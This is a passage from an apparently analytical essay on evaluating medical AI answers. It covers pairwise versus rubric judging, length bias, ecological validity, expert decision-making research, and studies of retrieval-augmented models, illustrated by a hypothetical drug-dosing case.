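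The 0.91 is easy to misread as the accuracy of a lawyer. Each pair of quality levels on each task received 17 comparisons on average. If every lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better version, the chance that a majority of 17 will choose it is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k}\approx 0.93$$

Pooling judgments therefore makes a panel nearly always right, even when each judge is right only two times in three. It can't make up for rubric items that miss the differences between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared versions from different quality levels item by item, the two versions earned the same points about three quarters of the time.

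That result may apply more to these particular rubrics than to rubrics in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. It also objects that the three quality levels raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what a rubric records. In the velotrine pair, for example, one answer is right about the dose and the other about warfarin. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed strengths and found a similar advantage for comparison, but only with language models as judges.

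### How much of the advantage was length

A more serious problem with the legal answers was that the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The excellent versions were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer version would have been right much more often than the lawyers were.

Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. They kept the excellent version in each pair and had the model write a new version at the lower quality level, longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

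To estimate the share that goes with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent version by $L$ percentage points, that being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and that everything else about it is worth $Q$:

$$70.3=50+Q+L,\qquad 43.7=50+Q-L$$

This gives $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$, so about two thirds of the excellent version's advantage is associated with length. If the two versions were equally long, the excellent version would win about 57% of the time. That isn't far above the 54.2% obtained with the rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the follow-up had no rubric scores. The estimate is also rough, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

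Some of the length effect may be reasonable, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis and the model may have written a better one when it had more room. Crowd workers don't always favour longer answers. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, though all the answers were short.

The length test suggests that the legal study and the one by Tripathi and colleagues reached opposite conclusions because of how their answer pairs were built. Tripathi and colleagues attached the appealing surface feature to the worse answer, while in the original legal pairs the better answer had it. The kind of judge can't explain the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues also tested eight language models, and all eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics. If comparison gives surface features more influence, it will look unreliable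 when the worse answer has the appealing feature and accurate when the better answer does. Its accuracy on medical answers would then depend on whether the longer and more confident answers are also more correct, which may differ from one pair of systems to the next.

### From lawyers to doctors

Comparison saved lawyers time and, after pooling, ordered answers better than isolated rating did when the answers' quality rose with their length. There is some reason to expect the same of doctors, who may also recognise a good answer more easily than they can list what makes it good. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics for legal work miss qualities that are hard to list, such as strategic judgement and persuasive force.

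But a medical answer often depends on facts that an expert can write down beforehand. "Gives 200 mg once a day" and "advises a clotting test within three days" are rubric items that are easy to write and mark. Persuasive force matters much less here, and may even be a drawback if the answer is wrong. To catch the error, a rubric needs an item for it, and *SoK* warns that rubrics don't catch every fundamental error.

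The results by experience are another reason for caution. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the intended better version in 74.3% of comparisons, 19 points more than with the rubric. Those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%, 5 points more than with the rubric. The senior group had only seven lawyers, who may have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as excellent. Still, the pattern fits the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts that a second answer helps least when the judge already knows the subject well. Studies that match specialists to questions in their own field, as Feng and colleagues did, may therefore gain less from comparison than the legal results suggest.

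None of these experiments had doctors judge the same answers both by comparison and in isolation. The claim that rubrics are less accurate in expert fields is based on one field and one set of rubrics, with answers whose quality was almost impossible to separate from their length. This evidence is a reasonable argument for trying comparison in medicine, but it doesn't establish that doctors judge medical answers more accurately by comparing them.

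### When both answers may be good enough

Choosing between two answers reveals little when neither is clearly worse, as one study with medical evaluators shows. For *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) collected 669 health questions from Reddit. Four models answered them: two large Aloe models, which the researchers had tuned for medicine, and the general-purpose versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 they had started from. Forty-nine medical evaluators made 695 choices between pairs of answers, judging accuracy, clarity and relevance. None of the six pairings of models produced a statistically significant winner.

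Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the questions were easy for all four models by professional standards, so doctors chose between answers based on personal taste. That is plausible for everyday health questions, but nobody rated the answers individually, and equally flawed answers would also be expected to split the votes evenly. Each pairing received only about 116 votes, so a model needed to win roughly 60% of them for the difference to be significant. The evaluators saw the questions in a fixed order and made about 14 choices each, so most of the votes probably concerned questions near the start of the list.

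Evaluators who couldn't decide could press a third button, which opened a box for their reasons. Their comments could show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

The models also differed in safety on another test, despite the even votes. When the researchers used prompts designed to draw out unsafe content, the larger Llama-based Aloe model produced it 7% of the time and the general-purpose Llama model 15%, with a language model judging what was unsafe. Ordinary health questions don't contain such attacks, so the doctors had no chance to see this difference, and their votes are not evidence that the models were equally safe.

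### Agreement and correctness

Researchers often judge a method by its reliability, meaning how closely different judges agree. Yang and colleagues, summarising research on educational assessment, report that both rubrics and comparisons can be highly reliable. Rubrics achieve this by telling raters what to look at, and comparisons by relying on people's ability to distinguish between two things. Yang and colleagues warn that with either method, judges may agree because they all respond to the same superficial cue. An outside measure of quality is a better check, and researchers in mathematics education have used ordinary examination marks.

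In the legal study, comparison did well without much agreement between individuals. Two lawyers who compared the same two quality levels on the same task preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions. Two people who each choose the better version with a probability of 0.669, independently of each other, would agree about as often:

$$0.669^2+0.331^2=0.557$$

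Physicians don't agree especially well in comparisons either. Feng and colleagues report 74% to 77% agreement between physicians who judged the same pair, but they counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step of each other on the five-step scale. Two people choosing ratings at random would agree 52% of the time by that standard. Weighted kappa, a stricter measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for which answer was easier to verify.

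Adding more judges makes the pooled result more stable, but it makes the result more accurate only if the typical judge is right more often than wrong. After Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the lawyers chose the lower-quality version 56.3% of the time. If the quality labels are right and that rate applies to every pair, a panel of 17 such lawyers would pick the worse version about 70% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 90%. Two panels of 101 would agree about 82% of the time, and when they agreed, both would nearly always be wrong. The same could happen with velotrine if most doctors don't know the dose for failing kidneys and the answer that doubles it reads better. A larger panel would then be more likely to prefer the overdose.

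## Does choosing between two answers resemble clinical decision-making?

Even if comparison doesn't make doctors' judgements more accurate, it could be the better test if it puts them in a situation like the one they face at work. Mingole and colleagues credit it with better ecological validity because they see it as "reflecting real-world clinical decision-making". Their cited source for this is a neuropsychology review.

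### The review behind the claim

In *Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research on executive function*, Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues (2024) examined 90 articles on tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and control impulses. The tests all imitated daily life in some way, for example by having a patient run errands in a real or mock shop. About a third of the articles called a test ecologically valid because its scores predicted how people functioned in daily life. Another third also required the test to resemble a real task. The rest used another criterion, such as resemblance alone, or left the meaning unclear. Only 28 articles defined "ecological validity". Suchy and colleagues ask researchers to define it or replace it with a more concrete term, such as criterion validity, which is how well scores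 agree with an outside measure.

The review does not test pairwise comparison and has no data on how doctors decide. Mingole and colleagues may have cited it only for the term, but they don't define the term either. They seem to mean likeness, since they use the word "reflecting", but likeness alone does not meet the classical definitions.

Neuropsychologists distinguish between verisimilitude, how closely a test resembles the real task, and veridicality, how well it predicts real performance. A test can have one without the other. Suchy and colleagues list many studies in which traditional tests that look nothing like daily life predicted how patients managed in it. In their own research, making a test more lifelike did not necessarily make it predict better. Their companion review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), covers 32 articles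 that claimed to have shown ecological validity. Only 19 based the claim on prediction, while others relied on participants' feedback or correlations with other tests.

Side-by-side comparisons of medical answers would be predictive if the system that wins them also led to better decisions when doctors used it on its own. Testing that takes a trial in which doctors make decisions with one answer, and Mingole and colleagues didn't run one. Their claim therefore depends on how closely choosing between two answers resembles clinical decision-making.

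### Resemblance to which decisions?

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, think that psychologists should stop appealing to "the real world" and name the situation they are interested in. They recall an 1899 dispute about Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which hungry cats had to work out how to escape from a box. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

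The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, used it more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue a person can perceive and the thing the person wants to know about. By this definition, citations in medical answers have high ecological validity if answers with citations are usually right and answers without them are usually wrong. If a retrieval system attaches citations to all its answers, right or wrong, a doctor can't use their presence to judge which of those answers to trust. A doctor who can't check the content has to rely on cues like this, both in a study and at work.

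Brunswik separately proposed a way to make results generalise, which he called representative design. Researchers first define the situations they want to draw conclusions about, then sample tasks and materials from those situations, just as they sample people from a population. For an AI study, the situation might be hospital doctors looking up doses of unfamiliar drugs during a ward round.

"Clinical decision-making" is a vague term. It covers both an anaesthetist with seconds to open a blocked airway and a surgeon who discusses two operations with a patient over several visits. Comparing two answers can resemble the surgeon's decision much more than the anaesthetist's.

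### Decisions that involve a choice

Doctors often have to choose between alternatives. A patient who is short of breath might have pneumonia, heart failure or a clot in the lung, and a test result that makes one more likely can make another less likely. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* describes a method for recording how emergency physicians generate and check possible diagnoses in real cases, including how many they consider.

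Treatment may involve even more comparison. In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) study what they call management reasoning, meaning decisions about treatment, further tests and follow-up. They suspected that it is more deliberate than diagnosis, because several treatments may be reasonable, patients want different things and there is often no single best solution. They could not confirm this from videos of 10 simulated consultations. They concluded that a doctor's behaviour, such as asking questions slowly or talking fluently, didn't reveal how much deliberate thought lay behind it.

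Still, if there is no single best treatment, asking which option is better may make more sense than asking whether one is right. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* notes that it is sometimes very difficult to call a treatment decision correct. Surgeons often have no guideline or strong evidence to settle such choices, so Gunaratnam and Bernstein (2018) interviewed 32 surgeons and trainees for *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making* about what leads them to prefer one treatment over another. Some of these decisions have exactly two options, as in early breast cancer, where the choice is often between removing the breast and removing only the tumour.

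Doctors also seek second opinions and read more than one source. A doctor who asks two AI tools the same question and gets two different doses has to decide which to believe, and a side-by-side study closely reproduces that situation. When one answer recommends an operation and the other antibiotics, choosing the better answer largely means choosing the better treatment.

### One answer on the screen

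Usually, a doctor who consults an AI tool asks a question and gets one answer, rather than choosing between two. The doctor can then act on it, check it, ask again or ignore it. The medical professionals whom Mingole and colleagues interviewed after the comparison described this kind of use. One imagined listing the causes already considered for an intensive-care patient's persistent lactic acidosis and asking what else to think about. Another thought a model could help a doctor who was seeing symptoms they had never seen before.

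The decision to act on one answer has a different structure from a choice between two. A standard account of treatment decisions, the threshold model, holds that a doctor should treat when the disease is probable enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. *How do physicians decide to treat*, which tested the model on case descriptions, found that doctors follow it in at least some circumstances. The same reasoning can be applied to an AI answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $G$ the gain from acting on a right answer and $H$ the harm from acting on a wrong one, both measured against not acting on it. Acting makes sense if

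$$pG>(1-p)H,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{H}{G+H}$$

If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, a doctor should act only on an answer that is more than 90% likely to be right. Suppose one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 80%. A doctor comparing them should pick the second, but a doctor who sees only the second should check the drug's label before acting on it. If the probabilities were 95% and 99%, either answer would be good enough to act on. Doctors in a side-by-side comparison judge which answer is more likely to be right, but in practice they need to know whether the answer they have is likely enough to be right to act on.

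A choice between texts also differs from a choice between treatments. Two texts may recommend the same drug at the same dose and differ only in how clearly they explain it, or a single text may describe three treatments and leave the decision to the doctor. In the velotrine example, a doctor with both answers at work could take the correct dose from one and the clotting test from the other. Doctors can't do this in a study where they must choose one answer, although combining sources is a large part of the reason for consulting more than one.

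Choices between treatments also involve the patient. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* lists shared decisions and continued monitoring among the differences between treatment and diagnosis. For *Enablers and barriers to using patient decision aids*, researchers interviewed surgeons who treat early breast cancer, and most described deciding together with the patient. One said that patients want someone to help them sort through the issues, not just to hear "these are your two choices, take a couple of minutes". Pairwise studies ask judges to choose in roughly the way this surgeon thought was inadequate for patients.

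### How experienced people decide

The psychologist Gary Klein's decades of research on experts at work cast doubt on the claim that clinicians decide by comparing options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have taken more than one course of action and asked how the officer had chosen. The table lists separately a fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with.

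| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Selected from options supplied by someone else | 0 | 0 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or under 12%. They never selected from options that someone else had supplied, which is what doctors do in a pairwise comparison. Klein and colleagues describe giving people such a choice as a standard way to study decisions in the laboratory.

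Klein (2008) explains how people can judge an option without comparing it to others. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, think of a typical response and imagine how it would play out. They do it if it would work, adapt it if it would almost work, and otherwise move on to the next idea. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. It works only if people's first ideas tend to be good, and a study of chess players found that the first moves they thought of were much better than chance.

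A doctor could test the baseline answer on velotrine in this way. On reading "200 mg twice a day", the doctor would imagine the drug building up in a patient whose kidneys clear it slowly, then lower the dose or look it up. A doctor who knows how kidney failure affects drugs could do this without a second answer.

Experts can also notice danger when a situation doesn't develop as they expect. One fire officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer had no idea why but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire had been in the basement. A doctor may similarly feel that something is wrong with an AI answer before working out what it is.

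Studies in medicine have found much the same. *Exploring Decision Pathways in Challenging Airway Management Episodes* (2017) reports interviews with anaesthesia providers about cases in which it was hard to keep a patient's airway open. The vast majority of decisions were found to come from recognition. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* cites a figure of 91% for anaesthetists in such cases, and says they usually took the first action they considered.

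Pharmacists checking prescriptions are perhaps a closer parallel to doctors reading AI answers, because they must decide whether something another person wrote is safe to act on. *Community pharmacists' decision-making patterns in clinical prescription checking* uses Klein's model to describe how they make that decision in simulated checks.

### Replies to Klein

Fires and blocked airways are emergencies, and the officers in Klein's study made most of their decisions in under a minute. A doctor choosing a drug for next month has more time. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* draws this distinction within surgery, where surgeons must rely on pattern recognition during a sudden haemorrhage but can think longer about how much tissue to remove.

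The stronger reply is that people ask an AI tool for help when they don't recognise the situation. In Klein's own data, officers facing an unfamiliar situation at the pumping station relied on recognition for 10 of 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere, and they usually deliberated in groups. *How do physicians decide to treat* also links unfamiliar problems to slower, more deliberate thinking. A doctor who has never prescribed velotrine is more like an officer at the pumping station than one at a house fire.

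This reply limits how far Klein's findings apply, but it doesn't show that pairwise comparison is realistic. Even at the pumping station, nobody chose between two ready-made options. When officers did compare options in the other incidents, they usually compared them on only one or a few points, such as time or risk.

Klein's method is also open to question. The officers described their decisions from memory, sometimes years later, and people may not notice an option they reject instantly. The researchers often had to suggest alternatives themselves to establish that there had been a decision to make, and they had no formal check on whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. However, the interviewers asked first about rules and deliberate comparison, and accepted recognition as the explanation only when the answers showed neither, which should have made comparison easier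 to find.

Even with only one AI answer on the screen, doctors probably often compare it with a plan they already have in mind. The interviewee who listed the causes already considered was doing something close to this. This differs from choosing between two AI answers because one option is the doctor's own and draws on knowledge of the patient that the model doesn't have. Showing doctors two AI answers doesn't reproduce this comparison, but an experiment could do so by asking them to write down a plan, showing them one AI answer and recording whether they changed the plan.

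Klein describes what experienced people do, which may not be what they should do. Pattern recognition alone can fail in complex cases, according to the paper on pharmacists. Cook and colleagues saw examples in their videos, including a doctor who chose a standard drug as soon as a patient had high blood pressure, without fitting the choice to that patient. If doctors at work tend to accept the first answer that seems good enough, showing them a second answer in a study could reveal faults they would otherwise miss. That would be a good reason to use comparison, but it depends on comparison being unlike practice.

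### How realistic the studies are in other respects

How closely a study resembles clinical decision-making depends on more than the format of its question. Holleman and colleagues discuss Mark Schmuckler's scheme, which considers the materials, the task and the setting separately, and warn that no formula combines these into a single verdict on how realistic a study is. Side-by-side studies are realistic in some respects and unrealistic in others, and they vary a good deal.

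The answers are realistic because they come from working AI systems, but the questions may not be. In the study by Mingole and colleagues, the questions came from 34 people at one university, mostly students, 22 of whom were in computer science or a related field. Some asked about real symptoms, some made up symptoms, and others posed as doctors with invented cases. Prizes of up to $1,000 were offered for the best-rated answers and to the participant whose answers doctors rated most harmful, which gave people a reason to look for questions that would cause a model to make mistakes. This could be useful for finding errors, but it makes the questions a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask. Feng and colleagues used real queries from medical practice, and MedArena collects questions from clinicians, so their questions are closer to practice.

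Seven people compared the answers for Mingole and colleagues: one board-certified physician, two second-year residents and four medical students. Students may approach the task differently from experienced doctors. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* describes a brain-imaging study in which medical students, residents and senior surgeons watched videos of gallbladder operations and thought about the next step. The students showed more activity than the other groups in a region associated with uncertainty when the video didn't state that step, but no group showed this activity when it did. A single imaging study about surgery is weak evidence about how people read AI answers, but it fits the view that beginners have to work out what experts recognise.

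Feng and colleagues solved this problem by matching specialists to questions in their own field, but specialists are unlikely to need an AI tool for those questions. A kidney specialist, for example, is the doctor least likely to need one for the dose of a drug in kidney failure. The likely user is a general physician or a surgeon, who knows less and would miss more errors. A panel of specialists can therefore judge which answer is right better than it can show how a typical user would react.

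Judges also know much less about the patient than a treating doctor does. *Does management reasoning constitute the backbone of the clinical learning environment?* gives the example of an expensive drug that does well in trials but that a patient can't afford, and so doesn't take as prescribed. A treating doctor may know this, or can ask. In the velotrine case, the doctor might also know that the patient lives alone and can't easily get to a clinic for a clotting test within three days. A judge who has only the written question may prefer an answer that would work very well for a typical patient but wouldn't help this one. More detail in the question would help, but the judge still couldn't ask the patient anything.

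It is harder to assess whether the time spent reflects practice. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues typically spent about two minutes on a pair of answers. A doctor between appointments might spend less than that on one answer, or ten minutes if the patient were very ill. In a study, each pair tends to get similar attention whatever is at stake, whereas a doctor at work can adjust the time to the difficulty and risk of the question.

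At work, a doctor can open the drug label, follow a citation or phone a pharmacist. Judges in a study that hides citations lose the most convenient of these checks. Hiding citations may put retrieval at a disadvantage if its answers are easier to verify than baseline answers. It may also help retrieval, because judges can't see when a cited source doesn't support the claim.

The largest difference is in the consequences. Klein and colleagues chose to study fire officers partly because choices in most laboratory experiments have no effect once the session is over. A doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for what follows and so has a strong reason to look for anything missing from an answer. A judge who prefers the velotrine answer that omits the clotting test puts nobody at risk, and may therefore give more weight to clear writing than they would at work, although none of these studies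 tested this.

### When lay people ask and clinicians judge

In about two thirds of the entries that Mingole and colleagues collected, the person asking wrote as a patient, and medical professionals chose between the answers on that person's behalf. This also differs from practice, because the professional choosing an answer isn't the person who would act on it.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a persistent cough has to decide whether to wait, buy something at a pharmacy or see a doctor. Medical professionals can tell whether an answer is correct and mentions the warning signs. They are less able to tell whether a worried reader would notice a warning in the fifth paragraph, because they know to look for it. In the interviews, one judge worried that a model might name a possible but unlikely illness and cause needless anxiety. Another feared that patients would take its advice as conclusive.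 Both concerns are about how readers respond, which the judges could only guess at when they voted.

Doctors may also rate an answer differently depending on who they think will use it. When physicians rated the baseline answers in isolation, the median harm score was 1 out of 5 for questions from people writing as patients and 3 for questions from people writing as medical professionals. Mingole and colleagues suggest that physicians judged the answers meant for clinicians more strictly, but the professional questions may simply have been harder.

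Doctors do a task closer to this arrangement when they check a draft reply to a patient's message before it goes out. The doctor knows more medicine than the patient and has to judge how the patient will take the reply. But the doctor normally sees only one draft, can correct it and may know the patient. To find out what lay people would do with an answer, researchers would have to show it to them and ask. Doctors could then judge whether what people said they would do, such as waiting another week with a cough, was safe.

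## The same model with and without retrieval

Mingole and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only whether it received documents. Each of their 34 participants picked one of four models current in 2024, typed in health questions and submitted the answers, 212 in total. The researchers then put the same questions to the same models with five passages from the medical-school collection in the prompt. The seven judges, most of them medical students, chose the more clinically appropriate answer in each pair.

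| Model | Pairs | Baseline preferred | Retrieval preferred | Neutral | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 | 0.122 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0.522 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 136 | 4 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

(Elsewhere the paper counts 26 questions for GPT-4o and 40 for GPT-3.5, so one pair may be in the wrong row.)

Overall, the judges preferred the baseline in 176 of 212 pairs (83%). But Gemini supplied two thirds of the pairs, so that figure mostly reflects its results. Without Gemini, the judges preferred the baseline 40 to 31, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The participants also chose their own models, so the four models answered different questions, which could explain some of the difference between Gemini and GPT-3.5.

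### The binomial test

The p-values come from a binomial test, which starts by supposing that the judges have no real preference and that each vote is like the toss of a fair coin. It then asks how often chance alone would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. If the losing side gets $w$ of $n$ votes,

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}$$

The factor of 2 is there because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising.

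For Llama, $n$ is 6 and $w$ is 0, so $p=2/64=0.031$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one judge had voted the other way, $p$ would have been $2\times7/64=0.22$. Testing four models also makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. A common correction for this lowers the threshold to $0.05/4=0.0125$, which Llama's result doesn't meet.

The p-value of 0.122 for GPT-4o comes from setting $n=27$ and $w=9$, which counts the neutral vote as a vote against retrieval. Analysts usually drop neutral votes from this test because they favour neither side. Dropping this one gives $n=26$ and raises $p$ to 0.17, while counting it as a vote for retrieval would give 0.25. All three values are above 0.05, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion that GPT-4o showed no significant preference.

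Wide confidence intervals weaken that conclusion. The 95% interval for retrieval's share of the decided votes runs from about 19% to 54% for GPT-4o and from about 41% to 71% for GPT-3.5. Judges could strongly prefer the baseline with GPT-4o and retrieval with GPT-3.5, and a study of this size could easily miss both preferences.

### Two hundred votes from seven people

Gemini's $p$ is about $2\times10^{-35}$, but this exaggerates the evidence, because the test treats all the votes as independent. Seven people cast them, about 30 each. A judge who dislikes answers that read like a textbook will bring that dislike to every pair. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent votes the data are worth:

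$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of votes per judge, and $\rho$ measures how alike one judge's votes are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Each judge saw about 20 Gemini pairs. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the 140 votes would be equivalent to about 48 independent votes, and if it were 1, to only seven.

Gemini's result holds even in the extreme case where each judge counts as a single observation. Retrieval won only four of its 140 pairs, so almost certainly all seven judges favoured the baseline, which would give $p=2/128=0.016$.

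Only one judge rated each pair, so there is no way to tell whether a second judge would have agreed, and no formula can make up for that. Other work suggests that this matters. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals scored instructions from several models, including Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval, and the variability between raters ranged from 4.2% to 85.8%. The panel that judged the pairs was also mostly students, and it is uncertain whether practising physicians would vote the same way.

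### Harm on one side only

Mingole and colleagues could not determine whether retrieval makes answers less harmful, which was one of their aims, because nine board-certified physicians had scored only the baseline answers for harm.

The physicians gave 46 of Gemini's 140 baseline answers a harm score of 3 or more out of 5. The judges preferred the retrieval version in only four of the Gemini pairs. If the judges saw the same baseline answers as the physicians, which seems likely, they preferred at least 42 of those 46 answers to the versions with retrieval. The retrieval versions may have been even more harmful, or the judges may have missed the harm or given it little weight. Without harm scores for the retrieval answers, we can't tell which explanation is right.

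The count of 46 is also uncertain. The form asked physicians to rate "the safety and harm" of an answer from very low to very high, so a physician who thought an answer was very safe could have entered a 5.

In the evaluation for *PACE-RAG* (2026), a system that recommends drugs, three medical experts judged which of two answers was safer and which was more accurate. However, both systems in the reported comparison used retrieval, so it doesn't show whether retrieval itself makes answers safer.

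### Why Gemini lost

The votes don't show why retrieval lost. The judges mentioned relevance to the question, how fully an answer covered the possible diagnoses, and ease of reading, but the paper doesn't link these reasons to particular pairs or models. It also doesn't report how long the answers were or whether the retrieved passages were useful.

The collection was meant for medical students and may contain little that helps with everyday health questions. That alone can't explain Gemini's 136-to-4 result, because all four models searched the same collection in the same way, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better with it. A modest loss of accuracy can't explain the result either, because judges will prefer one side almost every time only if they see a difference almost every time. Gemini may have stuck closely to passages that didn't address the question, or repeatedly said that the documents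 didn't contain the answer.

The two sets of answers may also have differed in ways other than retrieval. The participants submitted screenshots, which suggests that the baseline answers came from the companies' public chat services, while the retrieval answers came from the researchers' own software. Chat services add their own instructions and formatting.

Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, discuss another study in which retrieval also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions about preventing a heart infection. They note that results depend on the entire setup, including the prompt and the retrieval settings. The study's finding makes it more plausible that Gemini's answers really did get worse, but not that they got worse in nearly every pair.

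### Checking every statement

Kim and colleagues examined how models produce answers with and without retrieval. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question both ways, which made 800 answers. For each question, the researchers had a list of must-have statements, the facts that an adequate answer needs to contain, with 1,924 statements in all.

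Nine medical students compared the retrieved passages and the citations with this list. Nine residents and clinical fellows then checked the answers for false statements and missing facts. Each of them judged all four answers to a question, in random order and with the reference lists removed, without knowing which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The eighteen experts made 80,482 judgements according to the revised version of the paper, and 80,502 according to the first version.

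The search was the first weak point. It returned sixteen passages per question, but only 22% of them were relevant, meaning they supported at least one must-have statement. None of the passages were relevant for 31% of the questions. Together, the passages covered 41% of the facts the answers needed.

The models then used the passages poorly. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama about a quarter. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked for a sample of these and could not verify the existence of 77% of them.

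The answers got slightly worse with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statement fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share that fully covered every must-have fact fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2 points for Llama.

These changes are small. Six points is 12 answers out of 200, and one point is two answers. Experts agreed only moderately on whether a statement was true, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study provides stronger evidence that this kind of retrieval failed to help than that it made answers worse.

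Pairwise comparison would struggle to pick up a change of this kind. The experts checked about 20 statements per answer. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 98.1% per statement would leave 68% of answers free of errors, because $0.981^{20}\approx0.68$. At 97.6%, about 62% would be free of errors. A difference of half a percentage point per statement could therefore produce the whole drop, and no reader of two answers would notice it. (GPT-4o's accuracy per statement actually fell by 1.6 points, so its errors must have clustered in some answers.)

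### How retrieval removes a correct fact

In the velotrine example, the retriever missed the passage on warfarin, and the model left out a warning that it had given when it had no documents. Kim and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real answers. They sorted the must-have facts by what had happened to the supporting evidence, then measured the percentage of those facts that each model's answers covered, counting partial coverage as half.

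| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

The bottom row shows the velotrine case, where the search missed the evidence for a fact. Llama covered 39% of these facts, down from 47% when it had no documents. The passages that the search did return may have led Llama to leave out facts it could have supplied from its training.

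The top two rows are harder to interpret. A model is more likely to cite a source for a fact it mentions, so cited facts would tend to show better coverage even if the documents had contributed nothing. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because the search ended before the model wrote its answer.

Irrelevant passages can also add errors. GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. When Llama was asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and used some of them in its answer.

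### Better search and stronger models

The revised paper also tests changes meant to improve retrieval. The model first answers without documents, and the system searches with that answer, on the theory that it will contain medical terms the question lacks. A filter that the researchers trained on the experts' relevance judgements then discards passages that look irrelevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. There are 2,374 exam questions and 1,278 difficult cases, the latter from the medical journal JAMA.

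| Model | Exam questions, standard retrieval | Exam questions, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, standard retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Improved retrieval beat standard retrieval for every model, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models got stronger. Of the nine models in the study, the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with improved retrieval than with none. A strong model has probably already learned most of what is in textbooks and published cases, so retrieved passages add little and can still lead to wrong answers.

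*Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports a similar pattern in rheumatology, based on automated scoring. The small model Mixtral had a diagnostic score of 72% with retrieval, and the much larger Nemotron-70b scored 71% without it.

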